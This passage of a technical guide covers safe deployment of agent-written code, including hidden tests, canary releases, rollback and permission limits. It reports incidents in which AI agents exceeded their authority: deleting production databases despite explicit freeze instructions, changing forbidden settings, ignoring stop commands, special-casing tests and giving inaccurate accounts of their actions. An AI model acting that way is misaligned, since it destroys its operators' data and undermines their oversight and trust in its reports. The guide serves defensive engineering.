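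The main nuisance is tests that fail at random, for example because a program responded slowly. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by accident once in 1,000 runs, 63% of runs will contain at least one false failure. Wang and colleagues reran suspicious tests 20 times to filter these out. Rerunning the suite until it passes is risky because some real faults also appear only occasionally.

Someone other than the agent should write the acceptance scenarios, and the company should keep them hidden from the agent, as StrongDM's team did. Staff who deal with customers may think of cases that the agent missed. For example, if a customer returns $60 of goods from a $300 order, the remaining $240 is below the minimum for the discount, and somebody has to decide whether the customer keeps it.

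A hidden scenario can itself be wrong. Before accepting each task in their benchmark, Fu and colleagues had agents try to cheat it. They also confirmed that each check passed with a known good repair and failed when nothing was done. The wholesaler could use the discount code's flag to test every discount scenario in the same way.

Hidden scenarios also become less useful as the agent learns about them. A message such as "expected $15.01, got $15.02" reveals much of the scenario, and an agent could write a special case to pass it. The release process should show the agent only whether the change passed, and the company should keep a few scenarios for a final run that the agent can't retry.

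A property-based test checks a rule against hundreds or thousands of inputs generated by a program. For the wholesaler, the rule could be the earlier metamorphic relation that splitting an order never changes its discount. The agent's first attempt at the repair, which rounded the discount for each shipment separately, gets about one in four random two-part splits wrong by a cent. Even 20 such splits would almost certainly expose the error. The testing program can then simplify the failing order to make the cause easier to see.

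Random inputs are much worse at finding faults that occur only at one exact value. If the agent wrote "at least $250" instead of "over $250", only orders of exactly $250.00 would be wrong. With random amounts up to $500, one order in 50,000 would have that value, so 1,000 random orders would have only a 2% chance of including it. The generator should therefore deliberately include amounts at and just around each limit.

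Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. For the discount code, one mutant might change 5% to 4% and another might change "over" to "at least". If the tests still pass, they probably have a gap. Some mutants don't change the software's behaviour, so a person or another program has to identify and exclude these. Running a ten-minute suite on 200 mutants takes about 33 hours of machine time. Many can run in parallel, though, and the company can limit the mutants to the lines that the agent changed.

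Traditional mutants are simple edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. To write harder tests for SWE-bench, Yu and colleagues had a language model produce realistic wrong patches that passed the existing tests. Three models voted on whether each patch differed in behaviour from the correct one, and a model then wrote tests to reject the wrong ones. These tests, together with extra tests for code that no existing test had run, strengthened the test suites for 50.2% of the tasks. An earlier test-generation tool did so for 2%.

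*SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates tests written by language models in a similar way. It runs the tests on several correct and incorrect patches for the same problem and scores how well the tests distinguish between them. The wholesaler could evaluate its own test suite this way, using its discarded repairs. If the version with the one-cent error passes, the suite isn't yet good enough to use for checking the next change to the discount code.

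### Replaying recorded traffic

Traffic replay sends recorded production requests to the old and new versions of the software and compares the results. Testers don't have to write expected answers by hand, and the recorded requests include combinations of products, customers and contracts that no tester would invent. Unlike a canary release, traffic replay doesn't expose any customers to the new version.

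A replay of the wholesaler's orders would have five steps:

1. **Record.** The company stores a day's 20,000 orders with everything that affected their price, such as the price list and contract terms at the time.
2. **Isolate.** It starts both versions from identical copies of the data and replaces outside services, such as the bank and the email system, with imitations, so that no customer receives a second invoice.
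3. **Measure the noise.** It runs the old version twice and compares the two runs. Differences here, such as new timestamps, can't come from the change, so later comparisons should ignore them.
4. **Predict.** Before running the new version, somebody writes down what should change. If the old version is the one with the discount fault, only the 400 split orders should change, and they should cost $15 less on average.
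5. **Compare.** It runs the new version and investigates every difference that nobody predicted, and every predicted difference that didn't occur.

The prediction matters because agents often change more than they need to. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' patches, 27% differed because the agent had changed something that the developers hadn't, and 5% because the agent had left out a change. If the agent's repair also changed how tax is rounded, the replay would show small differences on thousands of unsplit orders.

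A replay can't show which version is right. Wang and colleagues could not tell which was right for two-thirds of their sample, even with the developers' patch to compare against. The wholesaler can check contracts and order confirmations, but a person still has to resolve any case that they don't cover. If both versions contain the same fault, their results will match and the replay won't reveal it.

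The recording also has to include the relevant cases. A type of order that occurs once in 50,000 orders has only a 33% chance of appearing in one day's traffic, but a month's 600,000 orders would include about 12 of them. Month-end and year-end jobs need their own recordings. A new feature has no recorded traffic, so a replay can check only that the existing features still behave as before.

Requests that alter data are harder to replay. For example, if a customer's credit limit depends on unpaid invoices, correcting one invoice may lead the new version to accept a later order that the old version refused. The two versions then differ on every later request that depends on that order. Resetting both versions to the recorded data before each request avoids this, but it's slower and hides faults that build up over several requests. The recordings also contain customers' names, addresses and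 prices, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the live data.

### Proof for small critical parts

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that code meets its specification for every possible input. Tests can't cover every input even for a simple calculation, such as the discount on an order that ships in two parts. There are about 250 billion ways to split an order of up to $10,000 into two shipments, counted to the cent. A proof can cover all of them at once, for example by showing that the discount code receives only the order's total, so no split can affect the result.

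Proving a whole business application correct usually takes too much work, because someone has to state exactly what each part must do and redo some of that work when the code changes. Proof makes most sense for small pieces of code whose mistakes would do serious harm or be hard to undo. At the wholesaler, a good candidate is the rule that the credit-note program never credits the same invoice twice. The proof would depend on assumptions, for instance that the database has saved a record when it reports success.

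A proof also can't detect a wrong specification, such as one that applies the $250 limit to each shipment. An agent that writes the specification as well as the code could make the same mistake in both, so a person should check the specification against the contracts.

### Outages blamed on AI-written code

Several recent surveys suggest that faulty AI-written code often reaches production. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) describes one from Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. In July and August 2026, 81% said that their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also estimated that 35% of AI-written code reached production before engineers fully understood it.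 An independent research firm, Coleman Parkes, carried out the survey for Undo (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

The 81% is a share of companies, so it is weak evidence about the risk of a single change. If a company made 500 changes a month with AI tools, and one in 1,800 caused an incident, it would have an 81% chance of at least one incident in six months. Large companies also had outages before they used these tools, and the figure doesn't show whether code written by people would have caused fewer. The managers answered from memory and judged the causes themselves, and Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging.

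Results from other vendors' surveys vary widely, partly because the surveys asked about different things. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 US technology leaders. According to Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*, 82% of them reported at least one production failure tied to AI-generated code in six months, though 94% rated such code better than human-written code at the time of review. Retool's *The State of AI Governance in 2026* covers only internal tools. Of its 307 respondents, 19% knew of an incident that an AI-generated tool had caused, and another 51% knew of none but couldn't say for certain. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, found that 21% of organisations had no automated checks that code must pass and relied entirely on reviewers.

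A company can get better figures from its own records. For each change, the wholesaler could note whether an agent or a person wrote it, which checks it passed, and whether it later caused an incident. After a few hundred changes, it could compare the incident rates of agents and people on similar work and see which checks the faulty changes had passed.

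## Releasing a change in stages and undoing it

A change that passes every test can still fail in production, because a test copy only imitates production's data, load and connections. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new versions and new settings triggered most of the company's incidents. A staged release gives the new version to a few customers first and keeps the old version ready to restore.

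### Six stages

The wholesaler has kept the flag off since the incident, so every customer still gets the old discount code. The corrected code could replace it in six stages:

1. **Test copy.** The company installs the exact version it plans to release, repeats the tests and the replay of recorded orders, and practises the rollback.
2. **Silent parallel run.** The old version continues to issue the invoices. The new one receives a copy of every live order and calculates a price, which goes only to a program that compares the two.
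3. **Canary.** The new version issues real invoices for 5% of orders, or 1,000 a day.
4. **Gradual increase.** The share rises to 25% and then 50%, with the same checks at each step.
5. **Full release.** The company confirms that every server has the new version, which then handles all orders. The old code stays installed behind the flag.
6. **Observation period.** Checks continue through at least one month-end and one deliberate restart, since many repairs in Incident-Arena didn't survive a restart. The company then removes the old code and the flag.

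In one day, the silent run prices 20,000 live orders, 400 of them split. As in the replay, the company must isolate the new version from the bank, the email system and the ledger. Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge real credit cards. Because of this isolation, faults in the steps after pricing, such as writing the ledger entry or sending the bill, appear only when the new version issues real invoices.

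The version being released must stay the same from the test copy onwards. A maintenance system could easily break this rule by patching the canary as soon as it detects a small fault. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating each altered version as a new candidate, because the altered version is no longer the software that passed the tests.

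### Comparing the canary with a control group

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a canary as a controlled experiment in which the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version. The wholesaler should assign each customer, rather than each order, to a version. If it assigned orders separately, a wrong invoice from the new version might push a customer over a credit limit, and the old version would then refuse that customer's next order. The refusal would count against the old version in the comparison.

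Both groups must run at the same time. Figures from the Monday after a release differ from those of the Sunday before it mainly because Monday is a working day. A program that has run for weeks also behaves differently from one that has just started, for instance because the long-running program already holds frequently used data in memory. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips therefore compare the canary with a newly started copy of the old version, called the baseline.

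Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how well they reflect problems users would notice. Failed requests and response times suit most software. The wholesaler should also track the number of invoices that differ from their order confirmations, the average discount on split orders, and the number of invoices per order, which should be exactly one.

The company needs to track each measure separately for the two versions. If the new version failed 20% of its requests, a canary that received 5% of requests would add only one percentage point to the overall failure rate, and people might not notice. The company also needs some fixed limits, because a canary that overloads a shared database slows down both versions and hides the difference between them.

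### How Kayenta decides

Kayenta is a program that makes this comparison automatically. Google and Netflix released it as open source in April 2018, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). It works with Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software, whose manual explains the standard procedure in Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*:

1. Kayenta collects each measure for the canary and the baseline, and checks that there is data for both.
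2. It deals with gaps. For an error count, for example, it may replace a missing value with zero.
3. It runs a statistical test on each measure and labels the canary's values "pass", "high" or "low" compared with the baseline's.
4. It calculates a score, which is the percentage of measures that passed. If nine out of ten pass, the score is 90.

The company sets two thresholds for the canary's score. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with 95 for success and 75 for failure, and running the canary for three hours, scoring it every hour. It also recommends at least 50 data points per measure. A failing score triggers a rollback, and a person can decide what to do if the score falls between the thresholds.

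These starting values could let the discount fault through. If the wholesaler puts 20 measures in one group and only the discount on split orders fails, the score is 95, which is a pass. To prevent this, the wholesaler can mark that measure as critical in Spinnaker, so that its failure alone stops the release.

A three-hour canary at a 5% share also covers only about 125 invoices, so there is an 8% chance (0.98 to the power of 125) that none of them is for a split order. The measure would then have no data, which doesn't automatically fail a canary, because an error counter may be empty when there are no errors. The wholesaler should require a minimum number of split orders before the canary can pass.

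Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the company runs it on new data every hour, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 hours is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes tests used at Netflix that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone looks at the results. With such tests, a company can monitor a canary continuously and stop it as soon as there is clear evidence of a problem.

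Some faults justify stopping a release after a single occurrence, without statistical evidence. For example, one invoice that differs from its order confirmation for a reason nobody predicted is enough to stop the discount release. The rule should switch off the flag before anyone investigates. Switching the flag is a class 2 change, so whoever approves the release should approve its automatic rollback at the same time. A named person should also have the authority to stop the release when no rule has fired.

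Most evidence of how many incidents canaries prevent comes from companies that use them. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### What a clean canary proves

If a canary runs without a failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives an upper limit on the true rate of side effects when no patient in a small medical trial has one. The same mathematics applies to invoices that a canary processes without a failure.

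Let p be the share of invoices that the new version gets wrong. The chance that one invoice is right is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent invoices are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were above a certain limit, a run of n invoices without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening. For large n, that limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

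| Clean cases at the wholesaler | Time needed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invoices of all kinds | 1 day at a 5% share | 0.3% |
| 20 split orders | 1 day at a 5% share | 14% |
| 100 split orders | 5 days at a 5% share | 3% |
| 299 split orders | 15 days at a 5% share, or a day and a half if half of all split orders go to the canary | 1% |

The first two rows describe the same day, but the overall limit of 0.3% is a poor guide to the error rate for split orders. A repair that still got one in ten of them wrong, or 40 a day after full release, could pass a one-day canary. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

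Sending half of all split orders to the canary exposes 200 customers' orders a day to a possible fault, compared with 20 at the smaller share. If the company checks each invoice before sending it, the first wrong one stops the release at either share, and the company finds it sooner with the larger share. If the check runs only at the end of the day, the larger share is riskier because more wrong invoices could go out before the company finds the fault.

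The limit also depends on how many errors the check catches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from finding none. If the wholesaler's check catches only 80% of wrong invoices, the 14% limit becomes about 17%. If 15 of the 20 split orders come from one customer with one contract, those 15 are not independent, so the 20 orders are weaker evidence than 20 from different customers.

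When the use of a system grows gradually, limited evidence can be enough to justify each step. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning for aircraft. About a thousand test flights can't show that a new type will complete hundreds of millions of flights without a software failure. But together with evidence from the software's development, they may justify confidence in a small fleet's first six months, and the record from those months can then justify a larger fleet. Researchers have proposed the same approach for self-driving vehicles, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

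After 1,000 clean invoices, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, the next day would produce about 15 wrong invoices if the change handled 25% of them, or 60 if it were fully released. If the 25% day is also clean, the company has 6,000 clean invoices and the limit falls to 0.05%.

### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores the old software but does not undo what the new version has already done. Customers still have the invoices it sent, the bank has still made the payments, and deleted records are still missing. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore calls for separate compensating actions wherever an agent's tools affect anything outside the system.

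**Payments and invoices.** The simplest protection is a delay. If the canary holds its invoices for an hour, the checks can finish first, and the company can discard any wrong invoice. Once an invoice has gone out, the company needs a compensating transaction, which is a new entry that offsets the earlier one, such as a credit note or a refund. The company should write and test the program that makes these entries before the release. Compensation is rarely complete. Customers will accept a credit for an overcharge, but some may refuse to pay a second bill after an undercharge.

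Software can hide a record from users immediately and delete it some weeks later. Until then, restoring it takes one command. The waiting period should be longer than it usually takes to notice a fault, although privacy law may require the company to delete some personal data sooner.

Changing a database's structure can make it impossible to roll back a release. Suppose each invoice record has one field for an order number. A new feature adds monthly invoices that cover several orders, so it needs a separate table that links invoices to orders. If the release replaced the field with the table in one step, the old version would no longer work, and the company couldn't roll back. It is safer to add the table and keep the field. The software writes to both for a while, a program copies the old links into the table, and the company compares the two. The software starts reading from the table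 only after that comparison. Deleting the field is a class 3 change, and it can wait until after the observation period.

This method is limited because the old field can't hold ten order numbers, so the company should issue the first real monthly invoices only once it no longer expects to go back to a version that relies on that field.

**Restoring from a backup** is a last resort because it also erases everything recorded since the backup. If the wholesaler restored last midnight's backup at 3 p.m., about 12,500 of the day's invoices would disappear from its records while customers still had them. The wholesaler would need a separate log of the day's changes to put them back.

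A company can't be sure its backups work until it restores one. Every few months, the wholesaler should restore a backup to an isolated system, time the restore, and compare the number and total value of invoices with the live records. The maintenance system must not have access to the backups, or one mistake could destroy both them and the live data.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty release. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the incident in detail. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

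Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

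Knight installed the new code gradually but began using it all at once on 1 August, when the exchange's program started. Before then, the new function had no orders from the program to process. A canary release that turned the flag on for a small share of orders that first morning would have limited the loss, but perhaps not by enough. Each of the 212 orders led to about 19,000 trades on average. If losses were proportional to the number of orders, a 5% share, or about 11 orders, would still have cost some $23 million. Knight also needed an automatic stop that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, which the SEC found it lacked.

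Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers while orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Switching off the flag at its source or disconnecting from the market would have been safer. The wholesaler can avoid the same problem by never reusing a flag, removing old code after the observation period, and practising each rollback with the kind of orders that will be arriving when it is carried out.

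Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a disaster-recovery test in October 2011, because one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. A company that rehearses a restoration must therefore confirm afterwards that production isn't using anything from the rehearsal.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

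The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such rules as configuration data, not code. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

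Several checks had missed the mismatch. The tests accepted any value for the 21st input, and the program that validated new rules assumed all 21 inputs would be available. Several earlier rules of this type had worked in production, but none of them had used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence about it.

A canary would have limited this failure more than any other stage. Machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program a particular kind of notification, so even a short canary should have revealed the problem. But a canary of 1% of the 8 million machines would still have included 80,000, so the first group would have to be far smaller, perhaps the company's own computers. Running the exact update on a few ordinary machines in the test stage would probably have caught the problem too.

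Withdrawing the update couldn't repair machines that had already crashed, and recovery was slow. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was just over 97% of the level in the week before the update by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them. The wholesaler's price lists and tax tables are also configuration data, and one wrong entry could affect thousands of invoices, so changes to them should go through the same stages as code changes.

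## Limiting what the system can reach

A staged release protects the wholesaler only from changes that go through the release process. An agent that has the password to the invoice database can delete every invoice without releasing anything. The wholesaler also needs to limit what the maintenance system can do. These limits work whether a wrong action comes from a vague instruction, a mistaken diagnosis, a bug or an attacker, so nobody has to predict the cause.

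### How often agents go too far

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. They built 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach shared systems. The right action was the same in every version of a task. Five combinations of agent and model worked through all 2,208 instructions in isolated test systems, with requests for confirmation turned off.

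The agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs, depending on the combination. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went beyond the intended scope 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. Across all runs, including those where the agent asked a question or did nothing, the rate was 27% to 46%. The models were mostly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and many instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often a strong model with clear instructions would overstep.

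Agents did worst when the target was unclear. Of the runs in which they acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were when the description fitted several objects. At the wholesaler, "delete the old price list" is a dangerous instruction if there are three old price lists. Even with an exact target, agents exceeded the intended scope in 31% of the runs in which they acted, for instance by using a broader command than the task needed.

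The agents were no more careful when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64% when it would affect shared or production systems. They exceeded their scope most often on tasks that involved shared systems. The rate was 60% for deployment and network traffic and 77% for infrastructure, though the infrastructure figure comes from only a few tasks. The rate was below 38% for all other kinds of work.

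Stronger models also make changes they aren't permitted to make. Fu and colleagues found that in 448 of the 1,948 failed repairs in Incident-Arena, the agent had changed a setting outside the task's permitted list. Of the 439 repairs with a detailed record, 261 changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, 70 changed a neighbouring setting, 57 changed the right setting by too much, and 51 changed protected database settings. The agents couldn't see the checks, so some may not have known that a change was forbidden. Out-of-scope changes made up a quarter to a third of failures for five of the ten models, including Claude Fable 5.1, but only about a tenth for GPT-6 Astra.

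OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of this kind of behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

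A company that wants its maintenance system to finish hard repairs faces the same trade-off, and it can't assume that the next version of a model will respect boundaries as well as the current one. Its limits should therefore hold whichever model the agent uses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems only after imposing an outside limit, cutting off their internet access.

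### A separate identity

A program acts in a business system under an identity, which is an account with a set of permissions. Credentials, such as passwords and keys, prove that the program may use that account. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, it can do everything the engineer can do, and the system's records won't show which of them took a given action.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows the risk, although its cause is disputed. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee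 told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent work without intervention in at least two outages, which were small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account and attributes what it calls a brief interruption to user error. It says someone misconfigured a role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later said the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

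In both accounts, the missing limit was a separate set of permissions for Kiro. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions. With its own identity and no permission to delete a production environment, Kiro couldn't have caused this outage, however broad the engineer's permissions were. The change also didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

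Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, which is a good reason to limit people's access as well. But that isn't evidence that agents and people make such mistakes equally often, and Amazon claims only that it has seen no sign that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

The wholesaler's maintenance system should have a separate account for each kind of work. The agent that investigates faults can use a read-only account, so a mistake during an investigation can't alter anything. Another program, with its own account, releases approved changes.

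### Read access by default

The many read commands in Clark and colleagues' tests suggest that most of an investigation needs only read access. In Incident-Arena, agents searched logs and measurements through a read-only interface, so they could not hide a fault by deleting the evidence.

Even read-only access can cause harm. Log files may contain customers' names and addresses, and configuration files often contain credentials. An agent that can read a credential can usually use it, so permission to read one file may let it delete a database. The wholesaler should keep all credentials in a separate store that the agent can't open, and search its code and old configuration files for any that staff have left there.

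### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of production data. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

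Crane wrote the next day that the backups had been on the same volume and that his latest usable copy was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He helped the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token gave access to the whole account and that the deletion took effect immediately. The two versions of events differ on the credential and the backups.

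| Question | Crane | Railway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No; every token has full power | Yes; tokens for a single workspace, project or environment existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
| Did the backups survive? | No; they were on the deleted volume | Yes; Railway also keeps backups off-site, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |

Each side seems partly right about the credential. The narrower tokens restrict where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe them as restricting what it can do there, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete production data. Events support Railway on the backups. It recovered the database after Crane had written his account, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports.

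The main missing safeguard was a credential that could only manage web addresses. A delay before deletion would also have made the mistake easy to reverse. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them on its website, but not when a program made them. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

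### Permission for one action at a time

A safer arrangement gives the maintenance system no lasting permission to make class 2 changes in production. To switch off the discount flag, for example, the system sends a request that names the action, the flag and the environment. Once a person approves the request, a separate program issues a token that can switch off that flag once, within the next 15 minutes.

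If the wholesaler needs two such tokens a month, a usable credential exists for at most 30 of the month's 43,200 or so minutes, or 0.07% of the time. A token like the one in PocketOS's file works at any time for anyone who finds it. The request must also identify a single object, which rules out the vague targets that misled the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests. If a request matches three price lists, the program can refuse it and ask which one is meant.

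People also forget what they have permanently allowed. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a technology reviewer whose Meta Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had set the permission to "Always" but thought the agent would still ask him about offers.

A refusal should include instructions for asking a person for help. Otherwise, the agent may look for another way to finish the task, as PocketOS's agent did when its credential didn't match. The software around the model also seems to affect how often it asks. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs with one coding tool and 10.5% with another. The researchers suspect that the first tool gave the model an explicit way to ask.

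### A check outside the model

An agent may not follow the instructions in its prompt. PocketOS's agent was operating under written rules against destructive commands. A Japanese overview of such incidents, @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, describes a similar case on Replit, a platform for building software. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent 11 times not to change anything during a freeze. The agent erased the production database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it judged that rebuilding the tables was the cleanest fix.

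A policy check is an ordinary program that sits between the agent and production. It compares each requested action with a list of permitted ones and refuses everything else. It doesn't take the agent's reasons as input, so a persuasive but mistaken argument makes no difference. The list should contain permitted actions rather than forbidden ones because nobody will think of every way to delete a database. The check must also be the only route to production, since an agent that can reach the database directly can bypass it.

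Some checks use a trained classifier to judge whether each action looks dangerous. Anthropic tested one for its coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 people. In each person's session, the company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. According to @IT, the participants refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. The difference is large, but Anthropic sells the product, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

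Blocking 89% is still not enough for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the classifier's errors were independent, there would be a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) that at least one got through. The wholesaler should therefore use fixed rules to refuse class 3 actions. A classifier is useful as an extra check on actions that the rules allow, such as a permitted configuration change with a strange value.

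### Limits on number and size

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. A limit on the number of changes an agent can make stops such a run early, even if each deletion looks harmless by itself.

The most a repeated action can lose is the number of actions allowed before a person reviews them, multiplied by the largest loss from one action. For the wholesaler's credit notes, the policy check could allow at most 100 at a time, each for no more than $50. The company could then lose at most $5,000 before the accounts department reviewed the batch. Without these limits, a program that confused cents with dollars would turn a $15 credit into $1,500 and give away $3 million over 2,000 invoices. The $50 limit would make the check refuse the first of those credit notes.

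The policy check must add up all the maintenance system's actions, including those of agents working in parallel. Otherwise, ten agents could each issue 100 credit notes, or one agent could start a new batch whenever it reached the limit. Some legitimate actions, such as a $70 credit on a large order, will exceed the limits, and the system should pass these to a person.

Settings need upper and lower bounds as well. Bounds would have blocked the excessive changes in the 57 Incident-Arena runs where the agent chose the right setting but changed it by too much. The wholesaler might allow three restarts an hour, because a program that needs more has a fault that restarting won't fix.

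### Backups and delayed deletion

Limits sometimes fail, so backups must stay out of the maintenance system's reach. They should be in a different account, with credentials that neither the maintenance system nor the engineers use for daily work. If possible, the storage provider should refuse all requests to delete a backup before a fixed date, whoever makes them.

Good backups help recover lost data, whatever caused the loss. In autumn 2026, the Swedish edition of the TV show *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. According to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* in Tom's Hardware, a newspaper's sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Nobody disputes that the backup system failed, and the producers had to edit the whole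 season again from the raw footage.

Frequent backups reduce the amount of data lost in a restoration. If orders arrive evenly, the wholesaler would lose at most about 830 invoices with hourly backups, compared with up to 20,000 with nightly ones.

A delay before permanent deletion has to cover the time when nobody is working. If the delay is 48 hours, data that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on a Friday is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff return. A week would be safer for business records.

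### A stop control

A stop control cancels the maintenance system's credentials and ends its running jobs. It must work without the agent's cooperation. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands.

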